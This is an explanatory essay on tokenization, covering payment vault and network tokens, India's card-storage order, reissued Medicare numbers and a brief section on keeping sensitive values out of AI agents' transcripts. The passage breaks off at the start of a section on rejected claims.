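# Replacing sensitive data with revocable surrogates, from payment tokens to AI agents

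## How a replaceable surrogate stands in for a sensitive value

Tokenization is a way of protecting sensitive data by keeping a stand-in where the data used to be. A shop that wants to remember a customer's card stores a meaningless string in place of the card number, and a separate, closely guarded system records which string belongs to which card. The stand-in is a surrogate, and a surrogate that such a system issues is a token. The payment industry took up the method in the 2000s. Relatives of it now protect identity numbers, patient records and text bound for AI systems. (Language models read text in small units that engineers also call tokens. The two share nothing but the name, and "model tokens" keeps them apart.)

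Nobody can recall a leaked value. Whoever copied it still has it, and the owner rarely knows how many other copies exist. The remaining remedy is to make the value useless to the people who hold it. A bank does this with a stolen card number by closing the number and issuing another, but the customer then has to give the new number to every shop and subscription that held the old one. Tokenization replaces the card number a shop holds with a surrogate that the shop can discard without involving the bank or the customer.

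### One customer record

Suppose a customer named Ines Marlow buys insulin every month from an online pharmacy. Her record holds her name, her card number (4000 0012 3456 7890) and her standing order. Without tokenization, the card number is stored in the billing database and probably also appears in backups, in the accounts department's spreadsheets and on the support desk's screens.

The rules for handling card numbers come from a body that the largest card networks founded, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) set out a typical exchange. For this record it would run as follows:

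1. The pharmacy's checkout program sends the card number to the tokenization system, along with credentials that prove which program is asking.
2. The system checks the credentials. If they are wrong, it stops and logs the attempt.
3. The system draws a random string, q7Rk20fXw93e, and writes the string and the card number side by side into the vault, the protected store that maps each surrogate to its real value.
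4. The system sends the string back, and the pharmacy stores that and discards the number.

The pharmacy's record now reads "Ines Marlow, q7Rk20fXw93e, insulin monthly." To get the card number back, an authorised program sends the token and its own credentials to the tokenization system, which checks them, looks up the row and returns the number, or an error if no such row exists. The payment industry calls this restoration "detokenization." The PCI Security Standards Council prefers that shops never do this. In the arrangement it recommends, the shop handles refunds, disputed charges and loyalty points with the token alone, and the card number exists only at the point of capture and in the vault.

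A token can serve for a single transaction or for many. If the pharmacy uses the same token for a customer every month, it can recognise her without knowing her card number, but anyone who reads the database can also link her purchases to each other.

A look-up token protects a card number because no calculation connects the two. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015), the only secret is the pairing itself. Tokens can look arbitrary and still fail this requirement. If an engineer sorted all the card numbers and used each one's position in the list as its token, a token halfway down the list would reveal that its card number was roughly in the middle of the range. Other systems compute the token from the card number with a secret key. *Several Proofs of Security for a Tokenization Algorithm* (Longo, Aragona and Sala, 2016) explains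 that such a system need not store the card number, only the key. Surrogates computed from the real value have a worse history than random ones.

European privacy law has a wider term, pseudonymisation, for replacing what identifies a person while keeping the means of reconnection separate. Those means can be a lookup table or a secret key, according to the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2025). In an example from *On overview of existing pseudonymisation techniques*, Drogkaris (2021), the row "Mary Adams, female, 23" becomes "1, female, 23", and a separate table records that Mary Adams is 1. Her sex and age stay in the row, just as the insulin stays in Ines Marlow's record.

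### When the surrogates leak, and when the vault does

Suppose a thief copies the pharmacy's customer database. The thief now has q7Rk20fXw93e but cannot work out the card number from it, or get the number from the vault without credentials. When the pharmacy discovers the theft, the vault's operator voids that string and issues a new one, m2Ut81cHz05b, for the same card, a process called revocation. The stolen string no longer maps to a card, and Ines Marlow keeps hers. The PCI Security Standards Council lists reissuing tokens among the responses a merchant should plan for, along with rejecting requests to restore card numbers from any system that an intruder may control.

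A token can also stay in use when a bank replaces the card. The 2015 guidelines from the PCI Security Standards Council allow the new card number to take over the old card's token, so the vault's operator changes one row and the pharmacy doesn't have to update its records.

The PCI Security Standards Council wants stolen tokens to "have no value", but a token meets this requirement only if it is designed to. Some tokens can themselves start a payment, so a thief who holds one may not need the card number. The council concedes that such a token may be worth as much to an attacker as the data it replaced. The usual answer is domain restriction, a rule that a surrogate works only for a stated device, merchant, purpose or destination. Pandy and Crowe (2018), in *Industry Perspectives on the Evolution of EMV Payment Tokenization*, give the example of a payment token that works at only one merchant.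 Longo and colleagues find the council's sentence about value "rather cryptic" and take it to mean also that a thief with many valid tokens should be unable to forge another.

If the vault itself leaks, the thief has the table that pairs every string with its card number. Voiding the strings then achieves nothing, because the thief no longer needs them. The bank has to replace the cards, the expensive remedy that tokenization was meant to avoid. A capable thief will target the vault because it holds in one place the card numbers that were once scattered over many databases. The PCI Security Standards Council calls it "the most attractive target for attackers" in a tokenization system.

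To limit the damage from a vault breach, the council's 2015 guidelines ask operators to encrypt the card numbers inside the vault, guard backups as closely as the original, and keep the tables of different merchants statistically independent, so that one breach need not expose every customer of the service. A thief who copies an encrypted vault without its key gains little. But encryption does not stop an intruder who takes over a program with the right to restore values. The intruder can request them one after another, and each request will look legitimate, so some systems slow down or reject unusual volumes of requests. The protection a tokenization system offers therefore depends a good deal on how few programs are allowed to request real values.

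### Encryption, hashing, masking and deletion

Other methods also keep a sensitive value out of sight. They differ most in what the owner can do after a leak.

| Method | Who can recover the real value | What a leak of the protected copy exposes | What revocation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization with random surrogates | Whoever the vault's operator authorises | A meaningless string | Voiding one row in the vault and issuing a new surrogate |
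| Encryption | Whoever holds the key | Unreadable text, until someone obtains the key | A new key and re-encryption, which do not reach stolen copies |
| Hashing | Nobody directly, but anyone can test guesses | A fingerprint that confirms a correct guess and links records | A change of the real value itself |
| Masking | Nobody, from the masked copy alone | The characters left visible | Nothing to revoke |
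| Deletion | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing to revoke, and nothing left to use |

Encryption scrambles a value with a key, and the same key or a partner key unscrambles it. The scrambled text still contains the value in a sense, unlike a random surrogate. A thief who takes encrypted card numbers today and the key next year can then read the numbers, whatever the owner has done to other copies in the meantime. With a random surrogate, the owner can delete the only link between the surrogate and the value. This difference was already contentious when the PCI Council published its first guidelines. iTnews' *PCI Council issues tokenization guidance* reported that one critic, Lane, complained that encrypted or hashed "tokens" do not remove the card number and are not a suitable alternative to random ones. He had a point, and the council itself described a token made by reversible encryption as an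 encrypted card number. The article's further claim that nobody could crack random tokens is too strong, since a thief can still attack the vault.

Hashing runs a value through a function that always gives the same output for the same input and that nobody can practically reverse. A hash could replace a sensitive value without a vault, but card numbers and phone numbers are short enough that an attacker can hash every candidate and look for a match. This is even easier if the attacker also has a masked version of the same number, in which only some characters are hidden. A masked 16-digit card number that shows the first six and last four digits leaves at most a million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can hash in moments. The PCI Security Standards Council warns about this pairing. Staff of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, reject the broader idea that hashing makes personal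 information anonymous, because a hash can still identify the person it belongs to.

Deleting sensitive data is the most secure option, and the council recommends it wherever possible: "If you don't need it, don't store it!" Tokenization is for values that somebody will need later. *A Survey on Property-Preserving Database Encryption Techniques in the Cloud* (2023) points out that with tokenization the owner must still store all the original data somewhere, which undercuts the reason for moving data to a cloud provider. The survey adds that researchers have often analysed encryption methods thoroughly but tokenization schemes much less, so some of these schemes depend on keeping their workings secret.

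### What revocation ends and what it leaves

The thief who copied the pharmacy's database did not get Ines Marlow's card number, but did get the word "insulin" next to her name, which the warehouse needs to fill the order. The thief now knows that she very likely has diabetes, and voiding the token q7Rk20fXw93e won't change that. Pandy and Crowe likewise write that a fraudster who breached a merchant using payment tokens would get the token and the transaction data that goes with it.

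A card number is dangerous because whoever holds it can use it to move money, but it works only while the bank honours it. Passwords and the access keys that programs use work the same way. Revocation is a real remedy for data that empowers its holder in this way, but it does not undo purchases a thief made before the cancellation. Some designs therefore keep the window for misuse very short. *Breaking the Target* (2017), an analysis of the theft of card data from the US retailer Target, describes a one-time token that works for one merchant and that the issuer can nullify after the transaction.

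Information such as a diagnosis causes harm when someone reads it and believes it. This doesn't require a bank or other institution to honour the information, so no institution can prevent the harm by refusing to do so.

Surrogates still help with data that is sensitive because of what it reveals, provided they are in place before the leak. Had the pharmacy replaced the name as well, the thief would have learned only that some customer uses insulin. That protection lasts as long as the mapping between surrogate and name stays secret and the remaining details, such as an address or birth date, do not identify her. Once someone has linked her to the record, issuing a new surrogate does not undo the disclosure.

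Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024) quotes the FTC's account of how this went wrong at BetterHelp, an online counselling service. The agency alleged that BetterHelp shared health data with Facebook, including hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements. Opening a new email account afterwards would not have changed what Facebook had already learned.

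Many sensitive values both grant access and reveal information. Some national identity numbers, for example, help to open a bank account and also encode the holder's date of birth. If such a number leaks, the government can issue a new one and stop the old one from being used to open accounts, but it can't make the birth date secret again.

### Why AI agents make this harder

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, writes a request to a tool such as a database or web browser, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. If an agent handles a refund for Ines Marlow and the software shows it her record, the record becomes part of the agent's transcript, which the model rereads at each later step. The operator may log the record, and the company that runs the model may keep a copy. An agent with a memory feature may save parts of it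 in notes for later sessions, and any tool request may send it to another company.

Programmers decide in advance where an ordinary billing program sends a card number. An AI agent's model composes each request as it works, and a web page or email it reads can influence what it writes. A sensitive value given to an agent might therefore end up in more places, and those places are harder to list in advance.

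The PCI Security Standards Council's 2015 guidelines keep full card numbers out of the logs of restoration requests, with a narrow exception for logs that the operator isolates from the tokenization data. The council's 2011 guidelines place any component that can exchange a token for a card number inside the zone that needs full protection. If the same rule is applied to an agent whose model receives the restored number as text, the zone must include the transcript, the logs, the memory and the model company's servers, and few pharmacies could secure all of that. Alternatively, the trusted runtime, the software around the agent that holds the mapping, can handle restoration. The model then receives only a handle, a surrogate that it can pass to a tool without access to the value behind it, and the runtime inserts the card number when the tool runs.

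An agent could issue Ines Marlow's refund this way without reading her card number. But it would need to know about the insulin to say whether a new medicine is safe for her.

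## Payment card tokens limited to one device or merchant

A bank can cancel a card number at any time, but every online shop that the customer pays may see the number, and anyone who has seen it can try it elsewhere. The payment industry first protected the copies that shops kept. Since 2014 it has also used tokens that replace the card number in the payment itself and work only on one phone or at one merchant.

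### From the processor's vault to the card network

In the 2000s, companies that process card payments for shops began keeping card numbers in their own vaults and giving the shops tokens to store. The PCI Security Standards Council wrote its 2011 guidelines with systems like these in mind. The pharmacy that sells Ines Marlow her insulin uses such a system. To charge her, it sends the token q7Rk20fXw93e to its processor. The processor looks up the matching card number, 4000 0012 3456 7890, and sends it across the card network to her bank.

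The token therefore protects the card number only at the pharmacy. Nobody beyond the processor can read the token, so the payment itself still uses the card number. Other shops where Ines buys things may store the same number with weaker protection, or none. Pandy and Crowe, who studied the industry for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, point out that a merchant with its own vault tokens is still exposed to fraud when card numbers are stolen elsewhere, because a thief can try a stolen number at many merchants.

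Online card fraud grew in the United States when banks moved to chip cards. Chips reduced the use of counterfeit cards in stores, and fraud shifted to online shops, where customers type in the card number and the chip isn't used.

In March 2014 EMVCo, a consortium owned by six card networks (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa), published a specification for a token that could travel across the card network itself. The shop sends its bank this token instead of the card number, and the bank passes it on. A token service provider, which runs the vault, exchanges the token for the card number shortly before the payment reaches the customer's bank. In its short industry guide, *EMV® Payment Tokenisation*, EMVCo singles out domain restriction as the feature that other tokens lack.

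These network tokens keep the card number out of the merchant's part of the payment, whereas a vault token only keeps it out of the merchant's storage. The customer's bank and the card network can also switch off each network token separately. Ines's bank can stop the token that the pharmacy holds without affecting her other tokens, but it can't act on the vault token q7Rk20fXw93e, which has no meaning outside the processor's vault.

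At first, the card networks were the only token service providers in the United States. EMVCo's second version, in 2017, set out the provider's duties in more detail and added rules for cards that customers save with online shops. By then, other companies were interested in becoming providers. The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, planned a service that would give each card network a mirror copy of the table pairing tokens with card numbers, so that the network could still approve payments when it could not reach the bank. The networks already handle those card numbers, so the copies may add little exposure, but having more providers still means there are more vaults to protect.

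Merchants also told Pandy and Crowe that they wanted to be free to opt out of network tokens for saved cards, depending on how the tokens affected their choice of route for each payment.

### One purchase with a phone

Suppose Ines adds her card to the wallet app on her phone and then buys bread. Under EMVCo's scheme the purchase runs roughly as follows:

1. **Request.** Ines types her card number into the app. The company behind the wallet, which has registered with the token service provider, sends the provider the number and asks for a token.
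2. **Identity check.** Her bank checks that the person adding the card is the cardholder. It might text a code to the phone number it has on record.
3. **Issue.** The provider generates a token, say 4895 3701 2264 9018, with an expiry date of its own. It records the token in its vault beside the card number, along with the rule that the token works only from this phone. The phone stores the token.
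4. **Payment.** Ines holds the phone to the bakery's terminal. The phone sends the token and a cryptogram, a code that it computes afresh for each purchase.
5. **Domain check.** The bakery's bank forwards both through the card network. The provider confirms that the cryptogram is genuine and that the payment fits the token's restrictions. If someone had typed the same token into a website, the payment would fail here.
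6. **Restoration.** The provider looks up the card number and passes it to Ines's bank.
7. **Approval.** The bank checks the account as it would for any payment and answers yes or no. The bakery gets the answer but never the card number.

The token stays the same from one purchase to the next, so someone who intercepted a payment could record the token and try to reuse it. To guard against this, the phone sends a cryptogram with each payment. This is a code computed from a secret key and details of the purchase, including a counter that goes up each time. Nobody can produce a valid code without the key, and if a thief resends a recorded payment, the provider can reject it because its counter is old.

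A website that has saved a customer's card has no phone to hold the key. In the 2017 version, EMVCo made the cryptogram optional for saved cards and left open where it would come from. Pandy and Crowe note that some providers may ask for a cryptogram on the first payment but not on later ones. When no cryptogram is required, the safety of a saved card depends heavily on the rule limiting its token to one merchant, and on how reliably the provider can identify the merchant making the request.

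### A theft at the pharmacy

The pharmacy replaces its vault tokens with network tokens. For Ines's card, it receives the token 4895 3701 8840 5527, which works only for payments to the pharmacy. Some months later, a thief copies the customer database.

The thief tries to buy a laptop from an electronics shop with Ines's token. The token service provider refuses the request because it comes from the wrong merchant. Loading the token onto a phone doesn't help either, because the provider never issued it for a phone and the thief has no key to make cryptograms.

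Fraud is still possible at the pharmacy itself. Someone who can log in as Ines, or who has broken into the ordering system, can place an order that her token will pay for. The provider would see a payment from the right merchant with the right token. Domain restriction limits the thief to this one shop instead of every online shop, but the pharmacy has to use its own passwords and fraud checks to prevent misuse there.

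Instead of targeting the database, a thief could tamper with the checkout page and copy card numbers as new customers type them in. Tokens can't protect the numbers at that point because none has been created yet. Pandy and Crowe saw the same weakness in the card networks' online wallets, where customers often had to enter the full card number to enrol.

Once the pharmacy discovers the theft, the provider replaces the pharmacy's tokens. Ines can still pay with her phone at the bakery, and her other subscriptions continue. If the database had held card numbers, her bank would have had to either send her a new card or wait to see whether anyone used the old one. According to EMVCo, one benefit for banks is that they replace fewer cards.

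### Replacing the token or replacing the card

The provider can change either the token or the card number it is paired with in the vault. In EMVCo's example, when a customer loses a phone, the provider deletes that phone's token and issues another to the new phone, and the customer keeps the card. The provider can also link existing tokens to a new card number, as with the pharmacy's old vault tokens.

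| What happens | What the bank or provider replaces | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Ines loses her phone | The phone's token | Her card and the tokens at merchants |
| A thief copies one merchant's tokens | That merchant's tokens | Her card, her phone and the tokens at other merchants |
| A thief copies the card number | The card number | All her legitimate tokens, once the provider links them to the new number |
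| A thief copies the provider's vault in readable form | The card numbers in it | The tokens, if the thief did not also get the keys for making cryptograms |

The third row shows the biggest change in customers' daily lives, because they no longer have to give each of those merchants the new number themselves.

Banks told Pandy and Crowe that they approved a larger share of payments after adopting tokens. Pandy and Crowe link this to the extra information banks receive about the company that requested the token. Fewer failures from out-of-date card numbers may also have helped, but their account does not separate the two effects.

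### When the merchant goes on charging

Suppose Ines also has a gym membership that she has tried and failed to cancel. In the past, getting a new card would have ended the membership in practice, because the gym's next charge would have gone to a cancelled card number. If the gym holds a network token, the provider can link it to the new card "without any cardholder input", as EMVCo puts it, so the gym can keep charging her.

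EMVCo presents this as a convenience, and for the insulin order it plainly is one. For the gym, it removes a crude way for customers to stop charges themselves. If Ines still owes the gym money under her contract, a dead card number would have stopped the payments but left a debt that the gym could pursue in other ways. If she owes nothing, she now depends on the gym or her bank to stop the payments.

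Tokens also allow a better remedy, because the bank or the provider could cancel only the gym's token. That would stop the charges without replacing the card or disrupting the insulin order. But Ines has to know that the gym holds a token, and her bank has to give her a way to cancel it. Pandy and Crowe foresaw that customers would have tokens in many places, and called on the industry to explain where the tokens were and how companies stored them.

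Visa offers banks tools that let cardholders see which merchants have their card on file and stop recurring payments. According to Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), 2 billion credentials (Visa's word for cards and their digital equivalents) are enrolled in the two main tools. This is the company's own count of enrolments, and it doesn't show how many people have used the tools to stop a charge.

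Automatic relinking could also preserve a fraud. A thief might have used Ines's card number to open an account with a game store a week before she noticed. The store may now hold a token for her card, as the pharmacy does. If the provider moves every token to her new number, the thief's account will be linked to that number too. To prevent this, somebody has to work out which tokens the cardholder asked for and delete the rest before the switch.

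### Recognising a customer without the card number

Besides taking payment, shops used card numbers, or just the last four digits, to find old purchases, run loyalty schemes and spot suspicious buyers. Network tokens disrupted these other uses because one card can have a different token on each phone and website, often with different last digits.

Pandy and Crowe describe a husband who buys something with his phone. His wife returns it without the receipt and presents her own phone, which holds a different token for the same card number. The shop can't match her token to the sale, so it typically gives her store credit instead of a refund.

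EMVCo's remedy was the Payment Account Reference, or PAR, an extra surrogate that is the same for every token of a given card. Nobody can use a PAR to pay or to recover the card number. The card networks required merchants' banks to be able to pass it on by October 2017. Interest then seemed to fade. Some merchants had already found substitutes, such as asking for the customer's mobile number.

A leaked PAR can't be used to spend money, but anyone who obtains the records of two shops can use it to link one person's purchases at both, which separate tokens would have prevented. A mobile number also allows this matching, and is worse in one respect because customers give it to hundreds of people and are reluctant to change it.

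### India's order to delete stored card numbers

In most countries the networks have used persuasion and incentives to get merchants to adopt tokens, but India's central bank issued an order. The Reserve Bank of India (2022) explained that merchants and other firms in the payment chain were storing card details for customers' convenience, that some of this data had leaked, and that in many countries a stolen number could be used online without any further check. It added that, within India, fraudsters could use leaked card details to deceive cardholders.

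The central bank barred everyone except card issuers and card networks from storing card numbers. In September 2021 it allowed tokens for saved cards as the replacement. To create one, a cardholder enters the card details on a merchant's site, consents, and confirms the consent through an additional authentication step. The token works only at that merchant, so saving a card with five merchants means going through the process five times. Creating a token is optional, and customers who decline can type in the card number for every purchase, which the industry calls guest checkout.

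The ban was due to take effect at the end of 2021, but the Reserve Bank of India postponed it to the end of June 2022 and then to the end of September. Editorji's *RBI pushes for tokenisation, here is why it matters to you* reports three extensions in all. The bank said it granted the last one because companies still relied on stored card numbers to settle guest purchases and handle disputes, and because few payments in some types of shop used tokens. Cardholders had created about 195 million tokens by then.

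In July 2022, the central bank ruled out another delay (*Restriction on Storage of Actual Card Data*, 2022). Everyone except issuers and networks had to delete stored card numbers before 1 October or risk penalties, including restrictions on their business. On the eve of the deadline, deputy governor T Rabi Sankar said there were roughly 350 million tokens and that about 40 per cent of September's transactions had used them, according to Outlook Business' *System Ready For Tokenisation As 35 Crore Cards Tokenised*. A few companies had not complied, in his view because they were unwilling.

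The order makes India a natural experiment of sorts, because a regulator imposed on the whole country a change that merchants elsewhere could postpone. It clearly increased adoption. A year after the deadline, *RBI to introduce new facility for card tokenisation* (Dubey, 2023) reported a total of over 560 million tokens, which people had used to pay more than 5 trillion rupees. The Reserve Bank of India counted over 910 million tokens at the end of 2024. By early 2025, almost 98 per cent of e-commerce transactions used tokens instead of raw card data, according to Outlook Money's *Why RBI implemented card tokenisation and how it makes online payments safer*.

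Deccan Chronicle's *RBI considering gold tokenisation says RBI exec director at GFF* later reported that a central bank official cited around 1.18 billion tokenized "cards" and 5 billion transactions. He probably meant tokens. A card saved with five merchants has five tokens, so the number of cards must be a good deal smaller.

Token counts don't show whether the order reduced fraud. A merchant that has deleted its card numbers can no longer leak them from storage, but the effect on fraud is hard to measure because the whole country switched on a single date, leaving no group of similar Indian merchants for comparison. A stolen card number alone is also of limited use where a payment already requires a second authentication step, so much of the benefit may have come in payments to foreign merchants that don't require one. A convincing test would compare fraud on Indian cards before and after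 October 2022, separately for domestic and foreign payments.

The Reserve Bank of India postponed the ban in June 2022 partly to avoid disruption, which suggests that it thought failed payments were a real danger. Comparing failure rates at merchants that switched early with rates at those that waited until the last week could have measured this danger, because the two groups operated side by side for a few months.

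Requiring consent at every merchant was inconvenient, and the Reserve Bank later eased the requirement. Cardholders could at first create a token only through the merchant's site or app, Dubey explains, but in October 2023 the Reserve Bank proposed letting issuing banks create tokens too. It then issued a circular that lets cardholders set up tokens for several merchants through their bank, as ThePrint's *Payments Council of India welcomes RBI decision enabling tokenisation through card-issuing banks* reported.

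Replacement cards may also work differently in India. Ujjivan Small Finance Bank's customer guide, *RBI Card Tokenisation Rules*, says that a merchant may ask customers to confirm a saved card again after the bank reissues it, and that this is consistent with the central bank's design. Such a request would give a customer a natural chance to cancel an unwanted gym membership, but a customer who overlooked one for a monthly insulin order could miss a delivery.

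### How many payments now use tokens

Tokens spread more slowly elsewhere. The global figures below come from the card networks, which want merchants to adopt tokens, and no outside body has audited them.

Visa had issued 10 billion tokens by May 2024 and more than 16 billion by the earnings call covered in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says Company Now a Payments ‘Hyperscaler’*. Visa's January *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) put the total above 17.5 billion, over three times the number of its physical cards. Later in the year, in Visa's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Ryan McInerney said that tokens accounted for more than 60 per cent of the company's e-commerce transactions. They covered just over half of its 5.2 billion credentials. These figures suggest an average of six or seven tokens per tokenized credential.

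The average combines regions with very different shares. Visa (2026) reports that in its Central and Eastern Europe, Middle East and Africa region, the share of transactions with tokens rose from 26 per cent in 2023 to 70 per cent in 2026.

Visa has also tried to eliminate guest checkout, in which customers type in their card details. Visa reports that it fell from 44 per cent of its e-commerce transactions in 2019 to about 16 per cent in fiscal 2025, and to under 4 per cent at its 25 largest sellers. Most of the remaining guest checkouts are presumably at small shops.

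Mastercard's *Annual CEO Letter* (Miebach, 2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of all the transactions Mastercard switched used tokens as of December 2025. Visa's figure of 60 per cent is not directly comparable because it covers only online purchases. Mastercard wants every e-commerce payment to use a token by 2030. Both networks now also issue tokens for purchases that AI agents make.

All these figures measure how much tokens are used, not how much fraud they have prevented. Simply comparing fraud rates with and without tokens would be misleading, because large and careful merchants tend to adopt new security measures first and would probably have had less fraud anyway.

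### Fraud that passes every check

As long as some shops accept card numbers, thieves can profit from them, even without stealing one. In an enumeration attack, a criminal submits thousands of online payments to find out which card numbers are valid. Visa's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company's detection system had scored over 60 billion US transactions in twelve months and flagged nearly 600 million, about 1%, as suspicious. The number of suspicious transactions helps explain why Visa wants to eliminate typed card numbers.

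A thief who has Ines's card number can also exploit the token system by adding her card to the wallet on his own phone. The provider will issue him a token if her bank's identity check is weak, or if he phones her, pretends to be the bank and persuades her to read out the code it has just texted her. His phone then produces valid cryptograms, and the domain check succeeds because the token belongs to that phone. He can now pay in shops with a number he could previously use only online, bypassing the chip that was meant to stop counterfeit cards from being used there.

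The arrangement therefore depends on the identity check at enrolment. EMVCo's first specification gave each token an assurance level. The 2017 version replaced the level with a record of which check was done and who did it, which banks and others use to judge the risk. In June 2026, Visa announced a trust signal based on how a token was issued and how its holder has used it since. This may catch a thief who starts buying electronics an hour after enrolling a card, but it is less likely to catch one who behaves like the cardholder for a while.

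When Ines reports the fraud, the bank can delete the thief's token at once without affecting the one on her phone. The bank also has to replace her card number, because the thief still has it and could enrol it again. Someone still has to bear the loss from purchases he has already made.

Revocation helps even less when the cardholder makes the payment herself. Suppose Ines uses her phone to order an insulin pump from a fake shop advertising them cheaply, and nothing arrives. Her token was on the right phone, the cryptogram was valid and she approved the amount. Every check in the system tests whether the payment came from the cardholder, and it did. Her bank may be able to recover the money through a dispute, but replacing her token or card would not help, because the seller already has her payment and never needed her card number.

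## Medicare numbers and South Korean customs codes that can be reissued

Ines Marlow's pharmacy can switch to a new payment token without her noticing, because the only copies that matter are on computers that the pharmacy and the payment companies control. An identity number is on a card in its holder's wallet and in the files of every clinic she has visited. A government that replaces the number has to get the new one to her, and she has to give it to her clinics.

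The United States has given new numbers to many people in Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. South Korea lets shoppers change the code that identifies them to customs. Both identifiers replaced older numbers that people can rarely change.

### Taking the Social Security number off the card

Until 2018, a Medicare card displayed a nine-digit Social Security number followed by a short suffix. Some cards showed a husband's or wife's number because the holder qualified through that person's work record. Americans also give their Social Security numbers to employers, banks and the tax authority, so a thief who found a card could try to take out a loan as well as bill Medicare. In PBS's *To prevent identity theft, government will issue new Medicare cards* (2017), Seema Verma, then head of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid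 Services (CMS), which runs the programme, said, "Criminals are increasingly targeting people age 65 and older for medical identity theft."

Congress had ordered the change in a 2015 law, with a deadline of April 2019. The Social Security Administration's *New Medicare Numbers and Number Change Requests* (2023) describes the format of the replacement, the Medicare Beneficiary Identifier. The identifier has 11 characters. The first is a digit from 1 to 9, the second, fifth, eighth and ninth are letters, the third and sixth can be either, and the rest are digits. The format leaves out the letters S, L, O, I, B and Z, which are easy to confuse with digits. CMS draws the characters at random, so they contain no information about the holder, and a married couple's numbers are unrelated.

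This format allows about 13 trillion numbers for roughly 65 million people, so a made-up number in the right format has about a one in 200,000 chance of being real. That gives fraudsters good reason to steal numbers instead of guessing them.

CMS started mailing the new cards in April 2018 and sent them to more than 61 million people in nine months (CMS, 2019). Doctors and hospitals needed longer to adapt and could bill with either number until the end of 2019. In the second week of that year, the new number appeared on 58 per cent of traditional Medicare claims. If a clinic billed with the old number, CMS returned both numbers on the payment notice, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS Issues Update on Transition to Medicare Beneficiary Identifiers*. From January 2020 CMS rejected the old numbers with a few exceptions, as the newsletter TCI Medicare Compliance & Reimbursement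 noted.

To return both numbers, CMS needed a table that paired them. The Social Security Administration and CMS still exchange data under the old number, which is based on the Social Security number. As late as February 2026, CMS's *Prior Authorization Data* (2026) ordered a fix to records that identified patients only by the old number. The new Medicare number is therefore a surrogate that a table links to the original, much like the pharmacy's token. It keeps the Social Security number off the card, but federal systems still hold both.

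### Breaches and replacement numbers

A person who suspects that someone has stolen her Medicare number can phone CMS and ask for a new one. CMS can also change numbers on its own initiative. According to the Social Security Administration's guidance, it does this in limited situations such as court orders, but since late 2022 CMS has done it in bulk.

In October 2022, ransomware hit Healthcare Management Solutions, a subcontractor that processed Medicare eligibility and premium records. CMS (2022) promised new cards to the people whose details the attackers might have taken. The following August, Moore (2023), of the American Academy of Family Physicians, told doctors that CMS was mailing more new cards after another breach.

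In two further thefts, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, in May 2023. Maximus, a contractor that handles Medicare appeals, noticed unusual activity within days, but CMS (2023) was still notifying additional victims in November. Wisconsin Physicians Service (WPS), which processes claims, repaired the flaw in early June 2023 and saw no sign that anyone had copied its files, but a second review in 2024 found that someone had. CMS (2024) announced that breach in September, more than 15 months after the theft.

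CMS (2025) disclosed the June 2025 case, in which intruders had opened online accounts in the names of Medicare patients. A much larger replacement of Medicare numbers took effect on April 14, 2026, according to Ritter Insurance Marketing's *1.3 Million Medicare Beneficiary Identifiers to Be Reissued in March 2026*. *Medicare Customers receiving new cards due to breach* (kready, 2026), a notice in a local newspaper, the Cannon Courier, then announced another replacement for June.

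CMS did not say how many new cards it issued because of the WPS breach. In its sample letter, it first promises every recipient a new number, then later promises one only "if your MBI was potentially affected". Sarah Stewart, an executive at the billing-software company TELCOR, puts the number of new cards at over 900,000 (Stewart, in *Medicare MBI Changes*). If she is right, nearly everyone who received the letter also received a new number.

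| Announced or effective | Cause | People affected or notified | New numbers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Ransomware at a subcontractor | Up to 254,000 | Promised to all those notified | CMS |
| August 2023 | A data breach | No figure | About 47,000 | Moore |
| November 2023 | File theft at Maximus | 330,000 more people | Only where the Medicare number was at risk; no count | CMS |
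| September 2024 | File theft at WPS | 946,801 | No official count; "over 900,000" according to TELCOR | CMS, Stewart |
| June 2025 | Fraudulent Medicare.gov accounts | About 103,000 | Promised to those affected; no separate count | CMS |
| April 2026 | Unclear | About 1.3 million | About 1.3 million | Ritter Insurance Marketing |
| June 2026, unconfirmed | A data breach | 1.4 million | "Some" of those affected | kready |

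Without the unconfirmed June wave, the table suggests roughly 2.6 million replacements, or about 4 per cent of Medicare's members. This figure is rough because some of these people may have received two new numbers and CMS published no count for others.

The reason for the April 2026 replacement is still uncertain. Ritter, a firm that supports insurance agents, reports that CMS's notice to health plans gave no reason. Ritter guessed that there had been a breach at a claims processor. Stewart reports that CMS said the purpose was to prevent fraud but gave no specifics. Bruno (2026) reports in *What to Know as Medicare Beneficiaries Transition to New ID Cards* that CMS said the cards followed a "data security incident".

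The Miami Herald's *Medicare Alert* identifies the incident as the fraudulent Medicare.gov accounts, but CMS did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and the victim counts and dates don't match well. CMS had counted about 103,000 people affected by the fraudulent accounts and promised them new cards within weeks, in the summer of 2025. The 2026 replacement covered nearly thirteen times as many people and came the following spring. CMS may have discovered more victims in the meantime.

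Another possibility is that CMS replaced numbers that had appeared in suspicious claims. *Information About Medicare Fraud*, a Canyon News column, describes a call the columnist and a client made to Medicare's helpline, where the client learned that her number had changed because of "possible exposure to fraud". The columnist's sister also got a new number that spring. The previous summer, someone had billed Medicare more than $9,000 for urinary catheters in her name, although she had no history of urinary or kidney problems. Two anecdotes seem too little evidence for this explanation, which CMS could easily confirm or rule out.

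The Cannon Courier's notice is weak evidence for the June wave. It gives an effective date of June 17 and a total of 1.4 million people affected, but CMS does not appear to have announced any such replacement. On June 3, the Miami Herald quoted a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center who knew of no current mass mailing. But the article's writer had received a new card, and a retirement consultant had heard of others in several parts of the country. These could have been early cards from a June wave or late ones from April.

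### Rejected claims and late revocation

When CMS reissues a Medicare number, it changes the surrogate itself, so every clinic, pharmacy and insurer that stored the old number has to replace it. A shop, by contrast, can keep its payment token when the card behind it changes.

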